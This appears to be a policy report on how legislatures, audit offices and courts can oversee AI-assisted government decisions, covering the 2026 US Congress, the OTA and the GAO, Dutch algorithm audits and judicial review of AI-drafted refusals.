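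Parliamentary systems can't rely on divided government, so some give the opposition its own powers. Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. In the US Congress, the minority can ask for documents but generally can't issue subpoenas alone. When Democrats asked officials and Trump's relatives to preserve records in November 2026, White House counsel Will Scharf replied that the Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone, according to AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*.

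### The 2026 midterms

Democrats will have that power from January 2027. They won both chambers on 3 November, and by 22 November they had 258 of the 435 House seats with four races undecided (The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026)). Trump keeps his veto, so Democrats will probably deliver far more oversight than major legislation, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026). The committees will also get more staff.

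Democrats' priorities for investigation include the Trump family's businesses, the Jeffrey Epstein files, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. At least two of the planned inquiries could lead to AI. Senator Mark Kelly wants to see the list of targets in Iran and to know "who made these decisions". Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped with targeting, so a complete answer would have to cover what the model contributed. Senator Richard Blumenthal wants hearings on DOGE, according to *Democrats Win Congress, Launch Corruption Probes Into Trump and Allies*, an AP story carried by Head Topics. DOGE used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cancel.

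These inquiries will show whether a committee that is willing to investigate can do so effectively without much technical expertise. One risk is that a committee looking for scandal has little reason to spend months on a benefits model that makes mundane mistakes, especially if an earlier administration of its own party bought it.

The White House has already begun to resist. Scharf told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reports that companies that disobey could lose their contracts and be barred from new ones. The administration says Congress has been harassing private companies to obtain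 confidential advice, and that companies answering on their own could disclose it by mistake. Presidents of both parties have claimed such a privilege, and courts recognize it within limits.

The order matters for AI because private companies supply many of the government's systems and often hold the best records of how they work. Previously, a committee could ask a vendor how it had tested a scoring model without relying on the agency. The vendor now has to tell the White House about the request and risks its contracts if it ignores an instruction to withhold something. Lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* say the order does not override a congressional subpoena. But it sets no deadline for the White House to respond, and they think it could delay investigations. They are also unsure whether it covers requests from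 the GAO.

A committee can take a company or an official to court for defying a subpoena, but this House has only two years. Another Democratic House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

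## Building expertise and AI tools in legislatures and audit offices

A committee can eventually get an agency's test results by subpoena, but a member who has never read such results may not know whether they are good or notice which ones are missing. Congress once had specialists who explained technology to members, at the Office of Technology Assessment. It closed the office in 1995 and has debated a replacement ever since.

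### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had to judge scientific programmes on the word of the scientists who would spend the money. During the 1972 debate on creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Representative Chuck Mosher said members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, he hoped the office would help Congress "more nearly match" those agencies and "ask sharper questions". The first aim, which is close to parity in expertise, takes far more people than the second. With contractors and a staff capped at 143 in its last decade, the office could realistically manage only the second.

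A board of six senators and six representatives set the OTA's policies. Each party had half the seats regardless of which held the majority, and the chair alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director and could issue subpoenas, and agencies had to supply the information the office asked for. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or for the senior member of the minority. Staff worked with contractors and outside experts on a report that compared the options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports and papers, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

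A full study could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before it arrived. Critics also accused the office of bias, most fiercely over missile defence. In a 1984 paper for the OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, expressed doubts about President Reagan's planned missile shield. Experts from the missile programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the paper's accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by the OTA's director commended it. The conservative Heritage Foundation praised the OTA's independence and quality controls but said some of the office's staff had put discrediting the plan ahead of balance. Members had wanted the OTA to test the executive's technical claims, but when it did, some Republicans concluded that it was working for the Democrats.

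Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on the legislature's own budget, acknowledged that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. Congress stopped funding the OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

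The OTA's job was to study technologies that Congress might legislate on, not to audit how agencies used them. A revived office could help members write a law on benefit-scoring systems, but someone else would have to find out whether one of those systems had wrongly flagged the woman who lost her disability benefit.

### The GAO's science and technology team

After 1995 Congress gradually gave this work to the Government Accountability Office. The GAO started in 2002 with a pilot study of biometric technology at the border, consulting 35 outside experts. By 2019 it had published 16 technology assessments, or about one a year. That year it created a dedicated team, which grew from 49 people to 157 by August 2023, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Between 2019 and 2022 the team produced 46 assessments and short explainers.

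The team also audits federal science programmes and works alongside auditors who can demand an agency's records. That makes it better placed than the OTA was to check an AI system in use. But Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers it only "better than nothing" as a replacement for the OTA, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

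The rest of Congress's staff had been shrinking. Between 1994 and 2015, the GAO lost nearly 35% of its employees and the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27%. The staff of the House science committee fell by almost 45% between 1994 and 2016. The Brennan Center for Justice thinks Congress makes expensive mistakes as a result. Its main example is a "virtual fence" of cameras and sensors on the Mexican border. The government spent nearly $1 billion on the fence between 2005 and 2011 before cancelling it. Signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007, but Congress seems to have relied on assurances from Boeing, the contractor.

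That example is weaker than it looks, because Congress had access to some of the expertise it needed. In October 2007 the GAO told Congress that the first section was late and that Boeing was having trouble with the software, and Congress kept funding the project. More specialists might have made the warnings clearer, but members would still have had to act on them.

### Technology offices in Germany and Britain

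Germany's Bundestag has had a technology assessment office since 1990. It contracts the work out to a research institute in Karlsruhe, and members from each party group help choose the topics. Six months after ChatGPT's launch, the office published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, according to Transformer. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, works inside Parliament. It is best known for four-page briefings, which doctoral students on short placements often help write. Its board includes members of both Houses and outside experts.

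The British format suits a member who has an hour before a debate, while the German office can spend longer on a subject and draw on a whole institute. Both have survived several changes of government. Cross-party control may have helped them survive, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the OTA's board was evenly split between the parties and Congress still closed it. Neither office audits ministries' use of AI, which is the job of the national audit offices.

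### Proposals for Congress

In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening the GAO's team and creating a congressional science adviser. It did not assess whether to revive the OTA, because Congress had declined to revive it for more than two decades. Two 2026 draft bills from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology follow the Academy's advice. Congress set up the commission as an advisory body, and its interest in expertise extends well beyond biology.

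The draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, published by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026), would make the GAO's team permanent and give it $13.4 million a year for ten years. At the GAO's 2020 spending of about $215,000 per employee, that would pay for roughly 62 people, well under half the team's size in 2023. The rest of the money would have to come from the GAO's general budget. The draft would also give the team "complete research independence" and a separate line in the GAO's budget request. But the comptroller general would still appoint the team's director, so if senators distrusted the comptroller general, as many distrust Eric Ueland, they would have reason to doubt the team as well.

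The other draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create the science adviser. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore would choose one of six candidates from the GAO's team and the Congressional Research Service. The adviser would brief members and help committees recruit specialists, and could require agencies to disclose information unless another law forbade it. The adviser would be easy to pressure, because the five-year term is renewable and either chamber could end it early by simple resolution.

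The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes adding about 100 people to the GAO's team to summarise research for members and connect them with outside experts. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* favours both a larger GAO team and a new OTA, with different specialities. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes that conservatives in particular still have doubts about the old OTA's methods and political baggage.

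| Proposal | Cost per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revive the OTA | About $100 million, according to Zach Graves, a co-author of a 2018 proposal to rebuild it | The law still exists, but the office has had no money since 1996 |
| Make the GAO's team permanent | $13.4 million | Draft bill, open to sponsors in both chambers |
| Appoint a science adviser | Not stated | Draft bill |
| Add a science hub to the GAO's team | About $21 million for 100 people at the GAO's 2020 cost per employee | Proposal |
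| Hire technical staff for committees | Depends on the number | Committees can do this now if they have the money |
| Use more fellows | Often paid for by outside funders | Already happening |

A few technical staff on the main committees and a larger GAO team would probably do more per dollar to check AI-assisted decisions than a revived OTA would. Committee staff know what their members are investigating, and the GAO's specialists can examine records with its auditors. Committee staff are partisan, though, and many leave when their party loses its majority. Congress could turn to a separate office with a politically balanced board if one party stopped trusting the GAO.

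### Fellows and industry money

Fellowships are the quickest way to bring in people who understand AI. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, trains existing congressional staff and helps run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

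Critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Even a scrupulous fellow may hesitate to criticise a company that funds her programme or might hire her next year. The industry already has plenty of influence. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent a total of $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, on all issues including AI, according to Transformer. That is slightly more than the OTA's last annual budget of about $45 million in today's money. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

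The two draft bills differ on who would employ the experts. The GAO's fellows would be its own employees for up to two years. The science adviser could take unpaid staff, who would need another source of income, and staff on loan from executive agencies. The adviser would also have to hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. An official on loan may know exactly where an agency's records are weak, but will usually return to work for the executive. Congress could accept outside help for general briefings and use only its own employees to examine a particular agency or supplier.

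### Does a stronger legislature restrain the executive?

Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, tested whether a legislature with more resources restrains a president. They counted the non-ceremonial executive orders (presidential instructions to agencies) issued each year from 1905 to 2013. They expected a president facing a hostile but weak Congress to issue more orders to get around it. A hostile Congress with enough staff could write tighter laws and watch agencies more closely, which would leave the president less room to act alone.

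One study estimates that between 1905 and 1944, presidents issued 55% more orders when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. From 1945 to 2013, they issued 10% fewer under the same conditions. The pattern changed around when Congress gained its own experts. Until 1946 it had typically borrowed them from the executive, but a law passed that year gave committees professional staff. The estimates take account of war, inflation, federal spending and differences between presidents.

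Bolton and Thrower also analysed the whole period together and let the effect of divided government vary with the number of committee staff, S. In this model, divided government changes the natural logarithm of the expected number of orders by

1.68 − 0.24 ln S

With 300 committee staff, about as many as Congress had in 1914, the estimated effect is 0.31, or about 36% more orders. With 2,500 staff, it is −0.20, or about 18% fewer. The effect changes sign at around 1,100 staff, but the estimates are too rough to treat that number as a target.

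The evidence is weak in places. Only six of the years before 1945 had divided government, although measures of ideological distance between president and Congress gave a similar result. The researchers had to estimate committee staff for most years before 1970 from the nearest years with data. The drop after 1945 also loses statistical significance if the second period starts in 1946 or 1947. Staff numbers rose at about the same time as Congress imposed new procedures on agencies, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed. The study also didn't count memoranda and secret directives, so a president who issues fewer orders may be using those instead.

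They also tested whether the president's resources changed the effect of divided government and found no significant sign of this. If legislatures had to match the executive's expertise, one might expect the executive's resources to matter too. This is only weak evidence against the need for parity, because the study measured budgets and staff, not how well anyone judged a technical question.

Staff don't help much if the legislature can't pass anything. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) argue in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* that executives are freer to act alone when parties are polarised and majorities are narrow, because the legislature is then less able to retaliate. Bolton and Thrower later extended their work to thousands of orders by state governors. According to the Hoover Institution, their book finds that governors, too, bypass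 legislatures that lack resources and powers.

### Audits of government algorithms

Audit offices have more direct evidence on automated decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit set out a framework for examining algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), because the government had no basic requirements of its own. It consulted many government organisations while developing the framework. A year later it applied the framework to nine systems, each from a different organisation, chosen partly because of the risk to citizens and businesses.

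The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine systems met all the requirements, including one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. The other six had various faults. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen. The national identity office had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs and couldn't verify for itself that the algorithm worked correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

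The auditors asked whether anyone had tested for bias, who was responsible for the system and who could change it, so they didn't need to know better than the police where crime would happen. A fairly small team can do such an audit, but a system can pass and still refuse people it should accept. Because the auditors looked for risky systems, the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are faulty.

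The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action in response to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The police and the migration service responded less willingly, and the audit calls their response "particularly worrying". The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The agency that pays state pensions had stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

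Two years later the auditors asked 70 government organisations about their AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the organisations had used 433 systems and had not weighed the risks of more than half of them. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, much as US agencies can avoid extra safeguards by concluding that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

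The GAO published its own framework for auditing AI in 2021, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. The errors it has found in agencies' AI inventories concern records and controls, as do most of the Dutch findings. To find out how often a system is wrong, auditors would have to decide a sample of cases themselves, which takes longer and requires people who know the subject.

It also helps if members of parliament follow up auditors' findings. The Dutch lower house's standing committee on digital affairs asked the auditors about their reports on several ministries in June 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

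### AI tools in parliaments

Legislatures mostly use AI for office work. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 over data security concerns, then announced a trial for up to 6,000 of them in September 2025. In March 2026 the Senate's administrators approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has one tool that searches its research papers and another that helps members draft amendments. Franklin De Vrieze's University of Birmingham article also mentions chatbots, scheduling, and discussions about using AI to review laws after they have passed, which is closer to oversight.

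A tool designed for oversight would look for patterns that staff have no time to find. The department that ran Robodebt, for example, said it couldn't read every tribunal decision. A current language model could probably sort a year's decisions by legal issue in a day or two, and one lawyer could then check the ones on income averaging. But the decisions were private, so parliament would have needed access to them first. A committee could use the same method to compare a minister's answers over several years, or to find test results that an agency mentions in one document and leaves out of another.

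### Choosing, paying for and switching off the model

In Congress, administrators in each chamber decide which AI products staff may use, and those administrators answer mainly to the majority party. The minority could get worse tools than the majority, or someone else could read the questions its staff ask, which can reveal an investigation before it begins. An opposition needs the same model as the majority and a private account.

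Relying on the executive to buy the tool is riskier. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency, arranged for all three branches to get Anthropic's Claude for a dollar. It ended the deal in early 2026, after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute with the company over military uses of AI. Congress could still buy Claude itself, but it lost the one-dollar price because of the executive's dispute with a supplier. A legislature can avoid this by signing its own contract and paying from its own budget.

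The supplier can also switch off the model, change it or restrict what it will do. A company that sells to both branches has far more to lose by annoying the executive than by annoying Congress, because the executive employs nearly three million people, while the whole legislative branch had fewer than 20,000 employees in 2015. This could matter even without sabotage, for example if the company is slow to help a committee that is examining one of its systems. Using a different supplier from the agency's reduces this conflict of interest and may also make the overseer less likely to repeat the agency's mistakes.

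Audit offices can examine both the executive's dependence on suppliers and their own. The Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, published a report on central government's use of cloud services in 2025, according to its *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* (2026). If an audit office runs AI on the same company's servers as the ministry it audits, a single failure or dispute could cut off both.

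An overseer can get more control by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. Nobody outside can then withdraw the model or read the questions, and auditors can keep one version unchanged for a whole inquiry and reproduce their results later. The overseer would need hardware, security staff and someone to fix the system when it breaks, and it would give up some capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap would be larger for a legislature that ruled out some of those models because it distrusted the country they came from.

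### Keeping up with new models

A four-month lag is short by the standards of government purchasing. A parliament that takes a year to buy a closed model could end up further behind than one that downloads a new open-weight model every few months. The open-weight model will often be the better choice for confidential files and long inquiries. The overseer can use the best closed model available for a hard technical question that involves no secrets.

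An overseer that catches up with the executive will soon fall behind again, because companies release better models every few months. To keep up, it needs a yearly budget for new models and a contract that lets it change supplier quickly. It also needs a set of past cases with known answers, so that staff can test each new model before relying on it. Retesting takes much less work than starting again, and the results would show whether an upgrade is worth paying for.

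Overseers don't always need the newest AI model, because the executive often doesn't use it either. In 2025, DOGE sorted federal employees' emails with Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023. An auditor could have examined that system with a much better model. Agencies with early access to frontier models are harder to keep up with, as are military and intelligence agencies, whose systems an auditor may not know about.

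## What courts need to review AI-assisted decisions

A judge sees only the AI systems that end up in a lawsuit, whereas a legislature can choose which ones to investigate. She often reviews a decision long after it was made, with only the documents the agency has handed over. Her task is usually to check the decision rather than remake it, and AI can make each of her questions harder to answer: was the decision lawful, did the agency give adequate reasons, did it treat the person fairly, and does the evidence support the result?

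### One refusal and four questions

Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to a researcher at McMaster University because her duties at work didn't match the occupation she had applied under. According to Minfin's *Канада отказала научной сотруднице в виде на жительство* (2026), which retells a Toronto Star story, the refusal letter listed duties such as assembling robots and working with electronics. Her background was in immunology, and she had claimed none of those duties. An AI tool had apparently invented them. The department says AI helps officers draft letters and group data, and that an officer makes every decision.

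Suppose she asks Canada's Federal Court to review the refusal. Judges there start with the officer's reasons, which would probably fail at once because the letter and the application clearly describe different jobs. But she would win so easily only because the tool's mistake was obvious. If it had written a plausible paragraph about her real duties, a judge could not have told from the letter whether any officer had thought about them.

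Courts usually guard against invented reasons by checking when they were written. In *Bista*, a 2026 student visa case that did not involve AI, the Federal Court refused to let the government's lawyers substitute their own reasoning for the visa officer's (*Federal Court remits case*, Canadian Lawyer). US judges apply a similar rule. This check can miss generated reasons, because software can write them in the same second as the refusal. Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. To find out whether an officer had considered the file, a judge would need the draft, any edits and a record of how long the officer had the file open.

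To decide whether the refusal was lawful, the judge has to know whether the software added its own criterion. The department has used machine learning since 2018, partly to pick out simple, low-risk files for faster review by an officer, according to Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services*. If a model had learned to treat an unusual career as a risk, applicants with unusual careers would face closer scrutiny for a reason that no statute mentions, and their letters wouldn't reveal it.

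Fairness generally means that a person knows the case against her and has a chance to answer it. Canadian courts require little of this for temporary visas. *The Federal Court’s dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) describes a January ruling that applied this low standard and rejected a claim of "mass refusal". People who lose a benefit they already receive can usually expect more protection. But they can't contest a score they have never heard of, and if they do hear of it, the supplier may say its method is a trade secret.

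A judge can normally check whether the file contains evidence to support the officer's finding. If the finding comes from a model's score, she also needs to know how often such scores are wrong and which version of the model produced the score in question. If the supplier has since updated the model, the agency may not be able to reproduce the score.

A US court would seldom reach these questions in a visa case, because it usually won't review a consular officer's refusal. It does review benefit refusals, but on terms that favour the agency. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker had claimed disability benefits. An expert testified about how many jobs he could still do, but declined to hand over the private surveys behind her figures. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that her testimony could still count as "substantial evidence", which is all the agency needs to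 support its factual findings. An agency could make the same argument for relying on a supplier's confidential model. The claimant's best reply would be that Biestek's lawyer could at least question the expert about her methods, which isn't possible with a model's score.

### What judges have managed to find out

The fullest US judgment on an agency's use of AI is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), which concerns humanities grants. According to the judgment, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT, or explained how anyone had chosen the grants. US law entitles a judge to the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers considered directly or indirectly, so McMahon ordered the government to supply the rest. It then produced about 3,700 more documents.

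The extra documents affected the result. In 2025, before she knew about ChatGPT, McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had no authority to cancel grants. She ruled for them on that claim too once she had the full record, including the prompt, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the two staff who had used them. ChatGPT had flagged grants for a history of the plastics industry and the restoration of a colonial house in Albany, and the government couldn't name one grant that the staff had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

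McMahon could not establish how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI", and the man who wrote the prompt didn't know either. She suspected that the chatbot had supplied reasons because it inferred that he wanted them. She couldn't test this, but she didn't need to, since the government had chosen the tool and adopted its answers. Her review was also easier because the instructions were in plain English, whereas a classifier trained on old decisions has no prompt for a judge to read.

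Canadian judges have found out much less. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man challenged a work permit refusal because officers had used a tool called Chinook. Fasken's *Federal Court Affirms the Assistance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that the court accepted that AI had assembled some of the officer's information, but called this irrelevant because the officer had made the decision. The judgment didn't settle what Chinook was. The department says that it is based on Microsoft Excel and contains no decision-making AI, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

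*Mehrara* (2024) also concerned Chinook. According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, the judge found the refusals unreasonable for reasons unrelated to the software. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how much the case allowed an applicant to learn about the technology behind a refusal as "not much at all".

Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, sees a coherent approach emerging from the Canadian cases, in which AI may assist people but not replace them. Bellissimo (2026) thinks the word "assist" lets the department avoid scrutiny, because risk indicators, case summaries and refusal templates shape what the officer sees. Bellissimo has the better argument on the facts of *Haghshenas*, because the judge could not know how much the officer had relied on the tool without knowing what it had shown the officer.

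Canada's Federal Court took a more demanding approach in November 2026. A refugee tribunal had cancelled the status of Dezso Horvath, a Hungarian man, for hiding a harassment charge. According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (2026), the tribunal quoted a Federal Court decision as saying that Canadian courts have always treated criminal harassment as a serious crime. The court could not find any such decision. The government's lawyer had noticed the problem and attributed it to a typing error. Justice Angus Grant said he did not know where the quotation came from or how it had affected the tribunal's reasoning, and held that this undermined the tribunal's decision. He also found other faults and sent the case to a new decision-maker.

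Nobody established whether AI had produced the quotation. Grant didn't have to know, because he treated the tribunal's failure to account for its source as a fault in itself. Judges could do the same with a score or a summary that an agency can't explain. This approach is harder to apply to a tool nobody knows about, because a risk score, unlike a false citation, usually isn't visible in the decision.

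European Union law gives people a stronger right to an explanation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a company relies heavily on it, so the rules on automated decisions can still apply when a person signs off at the end. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it ruled that people can demand to know which of their data such a system used and how. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Both cases concerned private firms, but the same data protection law covers most public bodies.

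### Deference after *Loper Bright*

*Chevron* (1984) was a dispute over whether the Environmental Protection Agency could treat a whole factory as one source of pollution. Justice Stevens found the case so confusing that he sided with the agency. For 40 years, US judges followed the test it set. A judge first asked whether the statute clearly answered the question. If the statute was ambiguous, she accepted the agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable, even if she would have read the law differently.

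The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's reading if it is thorough and consistent, and Congress can still leave a choice to an agency. Courts also still defer to agencies on facts and technical judgement. In 1983 the Court said that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Seven County* (2025), it told them to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reviews.

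AI can make a legal question look like a technical one. Suppose a statute gives a benefit to people who can't do "substantial" work, and a model trained on past decisions learns to refuse anyone who works more than ten hours a week. Nobody at the agency decided that ten hours was substantial. A judge must now examine the cut-off for herself if it is an interpretation of the statute, but should largely defer if it is a technical judgement about who is able to work. The agency therefore has a strong incentive to call it technical. A tester could expose the cut-off by running the same claim through the model at nine hours and at eleven, so claimants' lawyers need a way to ask for such tests.

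O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the case for deference still holds if AI gives courts expertise comparable to the executive's. The case would weaken on some factual questions. But judges also defer because Congress gave certain choices to an agency, and AI tools don't change that. A judge might use a model to estimate how many honest claimants a fraud filter will delay, but people who answer to voters should decide how many delays are acceptable for each fraud caught.

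Another practical objection is that hundreds of trial judges running their own analyses could reach different conclusions about the same national system, and each judge would need to be at least as accurate as the agency to justify replacing its answer. Judges can more safely use AI to find contradictions in the record and then make the agency explain them. Under Caputo's deference to audit, auditors would do most of the technical checking.

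Who an AI system harms can also be a reason for courts to defer less. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) starts from a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case, which suggested that judges should usually trust legislatures on economic matters but look harder at laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities", who can't easily protect themselves through politics. Katyal thinks AI creates a similar problem, because minorities are often missing from training data or appear in it too often. On this view, a judge should consider who suffers from a system's mistakes as well as who understands it best. The main obstacle in US constitutional law is that claimants generally have to prove that the government meant to discriminate, and, as Katyal notes, a model can treat groups differently without its designer intending it.

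### Where judges can get technical help

In an ordinary challenge to a US agency, the judge works from the agency's record and can't call experts to try the question again. Outside experts can usually do little more than explain technical terms or point out that something is missing. Constitutional claims like the Houston teachers' allow more expert evidence.

Each side normally hires its own experts. This costs the courts almost nothing, but it favours the agency, which has its own staff and its supplier's engineers, while a claimant may have one legal aid lawyer. A US claimant who wins can sometimes recover the cost of an expert, but someone has to pay it up front. Each expert also has a reason to favour the side that pays them.

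Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert instead. In a survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of them said they had ever done so. In a civil case, the judge decides how the parties split the expert's fee, so she could make the agency pay most of it. Finding an expert who is truly neutral is harder, because many people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that make it or hope to. A judge may also treat the expert's opinion as final, which in effect lets the expert decide the case.

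A technical adviser can privately teach a judge what an error rate means or which logs to ask for, quickly and at low cost. But the parties don't hear these conversations, so they can't correct a mistake or object to a slant. At the least, the judge should tell them who the adviser is and give them a written summary of the advice.

A specialist court gains experience that ordinary judges don't get. The US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims hears appeals from Veterans Affairs, a heavy user of AI, so its judges could get to know a few systems well. But a court that deals with one department every day may start to share its assumptions, and a president has more to gain from choosing its judges carefully. *Trump v. Slaughter* also left unsettled whether such judges are safe from dismissal.

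Training is cheap and can have large effects, so it matters who provides it. From 1976 to 1999 the legal scholar Henry Manne ran short economics courses for US judges, partly with corporate money. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compare judges' rulings before and after the courses, and report that the judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often after attending. AI companies would have an interest in funding similar courses on AI, so courts should pay for their own.

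The Netherlands has a foundation that supplies administrative judges with independent experts on environmental and planning disputes. A similar foundation for algorithms would probably give courts the best value. One team could examine a system once and help every judge who has a case about it, and both sides could read and challenge the team's report. The courts or the legislature would have to fund the foundation, since a ministry that paid for the experts could also cut their funding.

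### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US judges check that an expert's opinion uses sufficient facts and reliable methods. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, for example when a witness who only ran the software reports a facial recognition match. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to the machine's output.

The proposed rule on AI evidence has progressed slowly, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee, chaired by Jesse Furman, published a draft in August 2025, but in May 2026 it decided to study the matter further instead of recommending the rule. It also rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence", because most commenters thought "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a term. Under the new version, whoever offers AI evidence must notify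 the other side and ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", a judge could accept other proof, which might include independent validation tests.

The committee planned a small conference on the draft rule for autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that even if the rule survives, it can't take effect for more than three years.

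The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover computer analysis. The conservative Washington Legal Foundation fears that it would encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). Some also worry that lawyers would use the rule to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The revised draft should reduce that worry because it normally requires an expert.

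The executive also has a say through the Justice Department, which is represented on the committee. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the first draft, with the department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department's objections may have been sound, but its prosecutors are among those who would have to meet the new standard.

The rule would help a defendant whom the police identified with AI far more than a claimant whom an agency refused a benefit, because it governs evidence at trial and most challenges to agencies never go to trial. The federal rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing either, so the rule wouldn't cover a federal version of the score in *Loomis*.

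### Judges who use AI themselves

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings that contained AI-generated errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words the law did not contain. Both judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that someone on their staff had used a chatbot and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

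Lawyers caught these errors because anyone can look up a quotation. It is much harder to notice when a summary leaves out the losing side's best argument. Errors can also weaken a check on government, as in the Mississippi case, where they gave the state an easy way to attack an order against it.

On 31 July 2025 the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that lets judges and their staff use AI. The office warned them against delegating decisions to AI and told them to verify its output. Individual courts can write their own policies. Under guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated the same year, judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name. That guidance also notes that Microsoft's Copilot Chat is available on their work devices.

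Giving every judge the same approved product makes it easier to protect confidential files, but it could spread one company's mistakes through a whole judiciary. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, are open to independent judges choosing their own models, but worry about a large technology company running a dominant product for the courts. They think AI should distribute power instead of concentrating it.

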